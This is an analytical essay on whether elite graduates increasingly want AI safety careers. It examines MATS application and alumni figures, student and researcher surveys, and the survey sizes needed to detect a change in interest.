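The application figures most relevant to elite graduates come from *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a 2023 forum post by someone who had helped run MIT's AI alignment group. ("EA CB" means effective altruism community building.) Over the previous year, the organisers had received about five times as many applications for AI safety programmes as for effective altruism programmes, despite similar outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with outstanding records, including winners and top performers in international contests, took part in the alignment programmes, compared with very few in the effective altruism ones.

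The organiser calls this evidence anecdotal, but adds that the experience was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, probably with somewhat lower ratios. A commenter also saw a lot of interest in AI safety at Carnegie Mellon, and little overlap between attendees of the two kinds of event.

It is unclear what share of MIT students with comparable records the two dozen represent. They would be 24 per cent of 100 such students, but 4 per cent of 600. The group is also rather mixed. It includes students who excelled in science olympiads and research competitions as well as in maths and computing, and seems to include some whose distinction was research experience. Taking part in a student programme is also a much smaller commitment than choosing a career.

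The fivefold ratio has a different weakness because it compares AI safety only with effective altruism. 500 applications against 100 would give the same ratio as 50 against 10, and the ratio doesn't measure how many students preferred a trading firm to both. It would also rise if effective altruism became less popular. The post appeared after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange closely linked to the movement, although the organiser thought the collapse had affected top students' opinions less than expected.

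The organiser was arguing for more resources for AI safety groups, and so had a reason to notice their successes, but also warned that the groups were too new for anyone to know whether early enthusiasm would last. The account is decent evidence that AI safety can attract some very able students at one university, but it doesn't show how large a share of such students they are.

### Who applies to MATS

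MATS, a research training programme, has much better records. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications in five rounds and the applicants' level of education.

| Round | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 44 per cent | 32 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 38 per cent | 34 per cent | 24 per cent |
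| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 36 per cent | 33 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 1,296 | 35 per cent | 36 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 35 per cent | 32 per cent | 8 per cent |

The accompanying text describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees and a modest fall in the doctoral share, but in the table the bachelor's share falls and the doctoral share rises until the last round. In that round the percentages add up to only 75, so about a quarter of applicants have no recorded level of education. The drop in the doctoral share from 28 to 8 per cent may therefore reflect missing answers more than a real fall in applications from PhD students. Level of education also doesn't show whether applicants studied mathematics or how good they were at it.

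MATS reports that undergraduates made up about a fifth of the fellows in roughly four recent programmes, and that about half of the people it accepts are usually working professionals. A change in applications could therefore come entirely from software engineers in their thirties, without any change in what graduating students want.

Applicants also tend to have some connection with the field already. In one recent round, they most often heard about MATS through personal recommendations, followed in order by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. A talented mathematician with no friends in the field could easily miss all six, and would then be absent from the application figures even though they might like the work a great deal.

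Applications also outnumber applicants, though only slightly within a single round. MATS (2026) removed seven duplicates from round 10.0, which left 2,203 people. The five rounds add up to 7,022 applications, but the number of people could be much smaller because MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a move to three programmes a year, so one graduate can now apply three times in twelve months.

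### Why people may apply without wanting the career more

Four things could raise the number of applications even if graduates' aspirations stayed the same.

One is the number of places. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme as its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A student who would not apply for one of 30 places might apply for one of 120. But competition also became much stiffer. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 and about 5.6 per cent in summer 2026. Those odds must put some people off, so expansion could raise or lower the number of applications.

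Pay may be another reason to apply. MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing for its summer 2026 programme. For winter 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, along with free housing and food. A student comparing the fellowship with a paid internship may choose to apply for the extra money. The winter programme also has seven tracks, including biosecurity, so some applicants may care more about pandemics than about AI.

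Publicity can increase applications to a programme without increasing the number of people who want the career, because some who already want it may not have heard of the programme. MATS advertised its summer 2023 programme more widely, including through Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, and expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat as a result.

Finally, graduates who can't find ordinary programming jobs will apply for more jobs of every kind, including jobs in AI safety. A researcher could distinguish this from growing interest in AI safety by asking applicants what else they had applied for. Someone who also applied to nine software companies probably wants a software job, while someone who also applied to nine safety organisations clearly wants to work on safety.

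Applying has also become easier now that chatbots can write the answers. MATS found that its selection process in effect penalised applications that a detection tool rated as partly written by AI, and recommended a clearer policy on using AI. If applicants spend less time on each application, each one is weaker evidence of serious interest.

Even sincere applicants may want something other than a career in safety. In survey results from MATS, the two benefits alumni named most often were greater research or technical skill (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), both of which would help someone get any job in AI.

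### What became of the fellows

In its summer 2026 advertisement, MATS said that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. Its newest figure is 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni. The newer figure includes people who finished more recently and may still be looking for work, so the fall does not show that fellows are losing interest. Both figures are much higher than a survey of ordinary graduates would probably find, but MATS fellows wanted the training, were chosen over most other applicants and then spent months working with a mentor in the field.

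The alumni surveys are more detailed but have more problems. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered one, and MATS warns that engaged or successful alumni were more likely to respond. The employment results also look wrong. In the text, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort, but in the table it is 83 to 100 per cent. Combining the cohorts in the table gives about 101 of 106 alumni at safety organisations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 people must be in both groups. Some alumni do work on safety at companies like Anthropic, but it is hard to believe that three-quarters do, and a mistake in classifying employers seems more likely. Relying on either set of percentages would be unwise.

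An earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), is easier to interpret. Of the alumni from the first four programmes, 46 per cent responded. Longterm Wiki's summary of the post gives 72 respondents, 78 per cent of whom were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the true share is probably below 78 per cent, but even 36 per cent would be a lot of people for such a small field.

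Some fellows who want to stay in the field can't find a job in it. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers people who passed a second round of selection and continued their research after the main programme. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety. But only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research and 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD. Another 17 per cent had not found employment by December 2024. Counting only salaried safety jobs would have missed most of the people in this group who were doing safety work.

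### Why destination data miss AI safety jobs

University surveys of what graduates do next avoid one of these problems because they cover the whole class, so the share of graduates entering each field can be calculated. Harvey Mudd's survey is about as complete as such data can be. But no published survey of this kind appears to have a category for AI safety.

Universities sort jobs by industry or employer, so people who go into AI safety are spread across several categories, as in the Harvard survey. The independent researchers among the MATS fellows would presumably count as self-employed, or perhaps as still looking for work.

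Lists of graduates' employers would be an unreliable guide to how many work on AI safety. Glass.ai estimates that only about 3 per cent of the staff at four leading AI companies work on safety. If that is right, one of 30 graduates who joined those companies might have a safety job, and a university that counted all 30 would greatly overstate the number. The count would be more accurate for a small organisation that does only safety research, but few graduates join any one of those in a given year.

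Researchers can look up graduates' jobs instead of waiting for them to reply to a survey. *U.S. Immigration Policies and the STEM Entrepreneurial Workforce* uses a panel of PhD graduates, and its researchers found employment outcomes for more than 90 per cent of them, including people who had not answered the second survey. They identified research and development jobs from respondents' descriptions of their work or from LinkedIn titles such as "research scientist" and "software engineer". The same approach could greatly reduce non-response bias in a study of AI safety careers. But those titles are equally common on safety teams and on teams that make models more powerful, so researchers would also have to find out what each person worked on.

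### Graduates who wanted safety work and took other AI jobs

In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, one commenter believed they knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes, could not or would not find safety jobs, and ended up in "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Another knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job at once, and had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job.

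Nobody in that discussion had good numbers. One participant guessed that university AI safety groups added about twenty times as much to safety research as to capabilities research, but did not trust the figure. Another thought capabilities research must get a larger share. A later check of more than 600 profiles of people from nine advanced fellowships, including MATS, suggested that about 4.5 per cent worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. The check was quick and relied on AI tools and a good deal of subjective judgement. It also covered only people who had won a fellowship place, and those who were turned down may have been more likely to take other AI jobs.

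Jobs can be hard to classify as AI safety or capabilities work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who described themselves as working on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another was doing "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to make AI safer. If an AI safety career is defined as a job whose main purpose is safety, the first would not count, the second might, and the third probably would.

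These moves matter for any estimate of aspiration based on jobs. Among all the graduates in a class,

share who enter = (share who aspire × entry rate among aspirants) + (share who do not aspire × entry rate among everyone else)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 graduates aspire to an AI safety career and 10 of them get one, while 5 of the other 950 enter the field without having planned to. Then 5 per cent wanted to enter the field, but only 1.5 per cent did. If twice as many graduates aspired to enter but employers still had only 15 places for this class, the share who entered would still be 1.5 per cent, even though the number who wanted to had doubled.

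Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, thinks the field is very small and that a shortage of founders, fieldbuilders and grantmakers has produced a "highly elite" job market. If so, the entry rate among aspirants is low and a count of jobs will greatly understate how many people want one. The effect on a count of *top* graduates is less clear, because they should find it easier to win one of the few safety jobs but also get the best offers from other employers.

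An introductory alignment course in 2022 provides real figures for the formula. It offered places to 342 people, and its organisers judged from the application forms that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. Two years later the organisers searched for everyone online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on it roughly full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 had not. Asking about aspirations at the start would therefore have missed about a fifth of the people who later entered.

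The organisers do not report how many people wanted a safety career at the start and never got one, which is the figure that would matter most here. If 170 people had wanted one, half of them succeeded, but if 255 had, only a third did. The people who took the course were already curious enough about alignment to sign up, so the entry rate among graduates in general must be far lower. The organisers also had an obvious interest in finding successes, though they looked for everyone and not only for those who kept in touch.

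### What happened to other scientists' plans

No study appears to have asked a whole class of graduates about AI safety careers and then followed them into work. Gates's follow-up covered a small number of established AI researchers. There is more research on other scientific careers.

For *Science PhD Career Preferences* (2012), Sauermann and Roach surveyed PhD students at 39 American research universities in spring 2010. Their analysis covers 4,109 students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics, and the response rate among people they contacted directly was 30 per cent. They asked the students to put "job availability aside" and rate the attractiveness of six careers from 1 to 5. Without that instruction, students who think a job is out of reach may say they don't want it.

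More than half of the life scientists and physicists gave a university research post their highest or joint-highest rating. Yet in official data from 2006, only about 14 per cent of people with doctorates in the biological sciences, and 21 per cent of physicists, held tenure-track posts (which can lead to a permanent professorship) five to six years after graduating. Anyone who inferred preferences from those jobs would have concluded that only a minority wanted to do academic research. Sauermann and Roach explain that outcomes reveal what people want only if they have a real choice. This also applies to AI safety, because it depends on jobs being scarce and not on anything peculiar to biology.

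The wording of the question affected the answers here too. Among life scientists, 53 per cent gave a research post their highest rating, but only 34 per cent called it "extremely attractive".

Sauermann and Roach also asked students near the end of their doctorates to recall how certain they had been about each career at the start. Among the life scientists, 18.3 per cent had once rated academic research highest but no longer did, and 8.7 per cent had moved in the other direction. The net fall was 9.6 percentage points, although 27 per cent had changed their minds. A survey that questions different students each year would measure only the net change.

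Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed 854 science and engineering doctoral students in 2010, when they were in their first or second year, and again in 2013. Surveying them twice avoided relying on memory, which is an unreliable record of earlier ambitions. In 2010, 80 per cent found an academic research career attractive. In 2013, 55 per cent of the whole sample still did and 25 per cent had lost interest, while 5 per cent had gained interest and 15 per cent were uninterested both times.

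Interest in academia was steadier among the 87 computer scientists. It also began at 80 per cent, but only 15 per cent of them (about 13 people) lost interest and 8 per cent (about 7) gained it, which left 73 per cent interested. These numbers are small, so the difference from other fields could partly be chance. The sample has no separate group of mathematicians. The response rates were 30 per cent for the first survey and 40 per cent for the second, but students who were keener on academia in 2010 were no more or less likely to answer again, once the researchers allowed for citizenship and year of study.

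The discovery that academic jobs were scarce does little to explain why some students lost interest in academia, because those who stayed interested became almost as pessimistic. Both groups began by putting the chance of a faculty job for someone in their field at 49 per cent, and this fell to 34 per cent among those who stayed interested and 29 per cent among those who lost interest. The groups differed much more in how they felt about the work. Interest in basic research held at 92 per cent among those who stayed interested in academia and fell from 87 to 53 per cent among the others.

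Something similar could easily happen in AI safety. A mathematician who imagines proving theorems about safe machines may find that most of the available work is programming, and lose interest without being rejected. But the 2010 students already had a year or so of research behind them and had seen professors at work every day. Final-year students know less about AI safety jobs than those students knew about being a professor, so their plans may well be less stable.

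Both of those studies compare one stated preference with another. The best evidence that preferences predict jobs comes from a later project, which Roach and Sauermann (2022) describe in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* According to Gies College of Business (2023), they followed more than 2,300 science and engineering doctoral students from graduate school to their first jobs. Both ability and career preferences strongly predicted whether a graduate joined a start-up instead of a larger, established technology firm.

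Start-ups are a fairly good comparison for independent safety organisations, since both are small, often pay less than big companies and appeal to people who want to make a difference to the organisation they work for. So graduates who say they want to work at a safety nonprofit are probably much more likely to do so than those who don't. But a stated aspiration can be a strong predictor and still be wrong about most individuals. If 10 per cent of aspirants and 1 per cent of other graduates entered a field, aspirants would be ten times as likely to enter it, but 90 per cent of them would still work elsewhere.

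Ambitions can also predict what people do much later. *Planning Early for Careers in Science* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2006) used an American study that began in 1988 with eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13, who said what kind of work they expected to be doing at 30. University of Virginia (2006) reports that the team analysed 3,359 of them who had earned college degrees by 2000. After allowing for test scores and family background, those who had expected a career in science were about twice as likely as the others to take a degree in the life sciences, and three times as likely to take one in the physical sciences or engineering. Pupils who were average at maths but expected to go into science were much more likely to earn a physical science or engineering degree than pupils who were strong at maths but did not expect to go into science.

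That last result is a reason not to assume that ability matters more than inclination. Otherwise, the study applies only loosely to AI safety careers. It measured degrees, not jobs, and a university can usually take another physics student more easily than a safety organisation can take another researcher. Pupils also reported what they expected to do, which is not always what they wanted. And every 13-year-old has heard of science, whereas some graduates will first hear of AI safety after they have chosen a career.

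Plans can also change within months. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 American PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine in March 2025, shortly after the Trump administration began making major changes to science funding. In *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, Agarwal reports that 44 per cent thought they were likely to stay in academia, down from 66 per cent six months earlier. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 per cent.

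In this single survey, people answered each question once for the present and once for how they had felt six months before. Someone angry about a cancelled grant might remember their earlier plans as firmer than they were. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, about a quarter of the respondents had answered the question about satisfaction with their PhD before the end of 2024, and those answers showed no sign of faulty memory. That is reassuring, but the check did not cover career plans. The team wrote to more than 13,000 people and only about 7 per cent replied, and the most worried may have been the most eager to reply.

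Sadun acknowledges that people don't always follow through on such intentions, and nobody yet knows how many of these scientists will leave. Even if the true fall was half as large, it would be a big change over six months. Safety nonprofits rely on a small number of funders, so news that a funder was pulling out could affect graduates in much the same way. A survey taken the following week might find very little interest in AI safety careers and poorly predict what the same graduates would be doing a year later.

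## Has interest risen over time?

Showing that interest has risen requires at least two surveys that differ only in their dates. Suppose a university asked its final-year mathematicians in 2026 and again in 2028 whether AI safety was their first choice of career, gave the same list of options both times and invited everyone through the registrar. A large enough rise would then be strong evidence that interest had grown. But if the university emailed the whole class in 2026 and handed out forms at a lecture on AI risk in 2028, the rise might only reflect who goes to such lectures.

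A survey that overstates interest can still show whether interest is rising or falling, provided the bias stays the same. If graduates who want AI safety careers are always twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 5 per cent will appear as 9.5 per cent, and a true share of 8 per cent as 14.8. A bias that changes is a greater danger. If those graduates reply at the same rate as others in the first year but are 65 per cent more likely to reply in the second, perhaps because AI has been in the news, a true share that stays at 5 per cent will appear to rise to 8.

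Students may come to understand a survey question differently even if its wording stays the same. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits concerned mainly with existential risks now has a near-monopoly on the term "AI safety". A student who once took the term to include self-driving cars might now think only of rogue superintelligence, and so answer differently even if their interests had not changed. Defining the term in the questionnaire would help, as long as the definition stayed the same in every wave.

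The timing of each survey wave can also affect the results. Mother Jones collected several very alarming forecasts from a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, including one from Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Students surveyed that November might have given unusual answers, so researchers would need more than two waves to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

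None of the student surveys described so far can show a trend in AI safety aspirations. No other student series that could do so has turned up, although a careers office or campus group may well have a little-known one. The Harvard and Princeton newspapers survey every graduating class but report no AI safety category. The extinction question from the 2024 Harvard undergraduate survey was asked again in 2026, but at a club event at a different university.

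The closest thing to a repeated career question is the statement about AI policy careers that Weichert's team used twice in 2024. Agreement fell between spring and autumn, but the two samples came from different courses and were so small that chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six.

### What machine learning researchers have said since 2016

The longest series on a related subject covers people who publish machine learning research. In 2016, 47 per cent of those surveyed thought AI safety should have higher priority. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report asking 524 researchers a similar question in September and October 2019. This time, 68 per cent wanted the field to have higher priority.

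The two samples were similar. The 2016 survey covered people with papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015. For the 2019 survey, the team invited 3,030 people, some with papers at the same two conferences in 2018 and some who had taken part in 2016. Of those invited, 17 per cent completed at least part of the survey.

The definitions were less similar, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may account for the difference. The 2016 survey defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems. The 2019 survey defined it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. The second definition could easily have attracted more support, because very few people object to making software trustworthy.

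Later surveys went back to the old definition, and their results suggest that much of the rise since 2016 is real and not a product of the new wording in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in October 2023, 70 per cent of the 1,329 researchers who answered the question wanted more priority for AI safety research. Some of them, chosen at random, saw the earlier definition, and the rest saw the same text with one more example, about measuring and reducing bias. The two groups gave almost the same answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

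The newest survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

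| Date | Who was surveyed | Want AI safety to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 47 per cent |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences, and some 2016 participants | 68 per cent |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | Slightly under 70 per cent |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 70 per cent |
| 2024 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 72 per cent |

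Most of the increase came before ChatGPT, which appeared a few months after the 2022 survey. Two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI followed in 2023, yet support for safety research barely changed. It rose another two points by the end of 2024, which could easily be chance. Researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the share who wanted more safety research changed little.

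One reason may be that respondents rate priority *relative to the present*. If society doubles its spending on safety research and 70 per cent of researchers still want more, they want a larger total than before. The share who want more can therefore stay flat while support grows.

The respondents have also changed. Each survey draws on people who have recently published, so the figure can rise because newcomers hold different views, even if nobody has changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future researchers use panels to track how respondents' attitudes change, which would avoid this problem. Widening the 2023 survey from two venues to six probably made little difference, because authors from the original two venues gave very similar answers to those from the other four wherever the team compared them. But the newest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading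 AI companies, Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its list.

This evidence concerns what researchers think society should do. We can learn very little from it about what they want to do themselves, and less about what graduates want. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents said that alignment was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems. Respondents had also spent a median of five years in their area of AI, so most had chosen their careers some time ago.

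### Students who change their plans because of AI

Recent student polls are more directly about careers, and they show that AI is affecting people's plans. The only comparison over time comes from a 2026 report by the British careers service Prospects at Jisc and the Institute of Student Employers. FE News' *AI early career fears rise* reports that 13 per cent of the students and early-career workers surveyed had already changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. Another 34 per cent were considering it.

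This rise is hard to interpret. FE News gives no sample size, so we can't tell whether the three-point difference is due to chance. The measure is also cumulative, because someone who gave up on journalism in 2024 could truthfully say in both later years that they had changed their plans. The share could therefore rise even if fewer people changed course in the second year than in the first.

Among those who had changed their plans, 69 per cent said the fear of being replaced had influenced them. That fear is a reason to leave a career, but people could move into almost any other field because of it. People who had hoped to become translators were much more likely to change direction completely, while many of those heading for technology or business adapted their plans to work alongside AI. Others pursued better-paid or newly created jobs linked to AI. Some of those jobs could be in AI safety,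 but nothing in the published figures suggests that many are.

A Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey of 3,801 college students found even more uncertainty. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that 47 per cent had given a fair amount or a great deal of thought to changing their main subject because of AI, and 16 per cent had done so. Technology students were the most likely to be considering a change, at 70 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in both healthcare and the natural sciences. Yet a quarter of the students now in technology programmes said they had already switched because of AI. Some of them had presumably come from other subjects, so AI seems to be drawing some students into computing as well as pushing others out.

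The Harvard Youth Poll surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 about AI in November 2025. AI was a major threat to their job prospects for 26 per cent and a minor one for 33 per cent (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service*, 2025). College students were no more hopeful than others, with 45 per cent expecting AI to take away more opportunities than it created for them and 16 per cent expecting the opposite (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Harvard Youth Poll*, 2025). The results include no question about working to make AI safer.

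Such fears could change many students' career plans without leading any of them into AI safety. Suppose that 100 students plan to be web developers and two plan to be AI safety researchers. Out of fear, eight of the prospective web developers then decide to build AI products instead, five apply for doctorates in machine learning and three retrain as nurses. In a survey, about 16 per cent of the students would say they had changed their plans because of AI, but still only two would want to work on safety.

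Interviews with computer science students at the University of Toronto suggest that something like this happens. For *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 students and interviewed 25, recruiting them with flyers and through other participants. The students thought software engineering and web development were vulnerable but saw AI research as more secure. Many felt they had to take AI courses or specialise in AI at graduate school, and some turned to other fields. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score was 4.8 for having learned, or felt motivated to learn, new AI-related skills, and 3.2 for having left or considered leaving their field.

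A student who moves into AI research for job security might well apply to a safety programme, because it is one way into AI research. Fear of unemployment could then raise the number of applicants without making anyone more concerned about safety. It could also make some students think harder about the dangers of AI, and bring a few into the field because of those dangers. To distinguish these effects, a survey would have to ask why people wanted the job.

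### Why visible interest might rise

Applications, course sign-ups and attendance at talks are the most visible signs of interest, and at least some have grown. MATS, for example, received 2,210 applications for its summer 2026 programme, compared with 1,184 two years earlier. The work may have become more attractive to graduates. Or it may be no more attractive to those who know about it, but more graduates may now know about it. It is also possible that the number who want the work hasn't changed, but more places and better publicity have persuaded more of them to apply.

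The number of applicants depends on all of these:

applicants = graduates × share who have heard of the field × share of those who want to work in it × share of those who apply

Suppose there are 10,000 top graduates, as in the first row below. Each of the other rows doubles one of the three shares.

| What changes | Have heard of it | Want the work, among those who have heard of it | Want the work, among all graduates | Apply, among those who want it | Applicants |
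|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 |
| The work becomes more attractive | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | 4 per cent | 25 per cent | 100 |
| The field becomes better known | 80 per cent | 5 per cent | 4 per cent | 25 per cent | 100 |
| More places or publicity for programmes | 40 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 |

A programme's applicants could double because more graduates want the work, because more have heard of the field, or because more places have led already interested graduates to apply. Counting applicants alone would not show which had happened, and a recruiter would want to know because each calls for a different response. If the field is merely better known, further publicity will stop helping once nearly everyone has heard of it. If more places have drawn out existing interest, the supply of willing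 graduates has not grown, and fewer of them may be left for the next expansion.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the same students in each wave whether they had heard of AI safety, whether it was their first choice and whether they had applied for a job in it. Greater awareness would raise the share who had heard of it, while new places or publicity would mainly raise the share who had applied. If the work itself had become more attractive, a larger share of those who already knew about it would make it their first choice.

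Comparing interest over time only among students who have heard of AI safety can be misleading. The first students to hear of it are probably the ones most likely to enjoy the work, because they read the forums and have friends in the field. As awareness spreads to students with less natural interest, the share who want the work among those who have heard of it should fall. If that share holds steady, the work may be gaining appeal. One remedy is to describe an AI safety job to all respondents before asking whether they would want it. Students who had never heard of the field could then give an opinion, and a rise between survey waves would be harder to attribute to awareness alone.

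The effect of publicity is easiest to test by experiment. A training programme could advertise at 20 universities chosen at random from a list of 40, then survey students at all 40. If applications rose at the 20 universities but the share of students who put AI safety first did not, the advertising would have prompted applications from students who were already interested. Without an experiment, it would still help to study programmes whose number of places, pay and advertising had stayed the same. A rise in their applications could not be due to their own expansion, although they might benefit from a larger programme's publicity.

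Growing awareness may explain less of any rise in interest among researchers than among students. By 2019 only 3 per cent of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed said they were not at all familiar with AI safety, broadly defined, and 15 per cent chose the top of the scale, which meant they had worked on it. Awareness therefore had little room to grow after that. There is no comparable baseline for final-year students, and many more of them could have first heard of the field since then.

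Greater awareness and more places seem the safer explanations for the growth in applications. MATS has expanded, and anyone following the news in 2026 would probably have seen warnings about AI. The work may also have become more attractive to the best graduates, but nobody appears to have measured that.

### How large a survey would have to be

Even if surveys used the same question and recruitment methods, small ones would miss all but the largest changes. Suppose the share of top graduates who put AI safety first rises from 5 to 8 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise (the study's *power*) and accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change when there has been none.

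If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares in the two waves, the number of random respondents needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With shares of 0.05 and 0.08,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

So the researchers need about 1,055 respondents in each wave, or 2,110 in total. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares, so the required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes only 432 respondents per wave, but detecting a rise from 5 to 6.5 per cent takes more than 3,700. If AI safety is a rarer first choice, detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800. Detecting the rise from 10 to 13 per cent in the Jisc series would take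 about 1,770 people in each year.

The table shows how likely researchers would be to detect the rise from 5 to 8 per cent with two random samples as large as those in existing surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy careers, public university, autumn 2024 | 117 | 15 per cent |
| Georgetown survey of doctoral graduates, 2019–20 | 254 | 28 per cent |
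| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | 30 per cent |
| Four-year college students in the Harvard Youth Poll, 2025 (Harvard Institute of Politics) | 324 | 34 per cent |
| Harvard seniors, 2026 | 680 | 61 per cent |
| Peking and Tsinghua students, 2024 | 1,028 | 79 per cent |

These figures are optimistic, because none of the surveys was a simple random sample in which everyone replied. Only the Chinese survey comes close to the required size, and it was open to any student who saw the invitation. Most of the samples also include students of every subject. The Harvard Youth Poll questioned more than 2,000 people, but only about 68 were in their fourth year at a four-year college, and perhaps only a handful of those were studying maths or computer science.

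Researchers would need to invite about 2,640 graduates in each wave to get 1,055 replies at the Crimson's response rate of 40 per cent, and nearly 9,600 at the Georgetown survey's 11 per cent. Many selective departments produce fewer graduates than that in a decade, so a single university could not run such a survey for maths and computer science alone.

A small class needs fewer respondents if the researchers only want to compare it with the next class. For a class of *N* graduates, the number needed falls to 1,055 ÷ (1 + 1,055 ÷ *N*). With 200 graduates in each year, that is about 168, or 84 per cent of the class, and a persistent careers office might get that many replies. But in classes of this size, a rise from 5 to 8 per cent is a rise from 10 students to 16, and the extra six could be friends who joined the same reading group.
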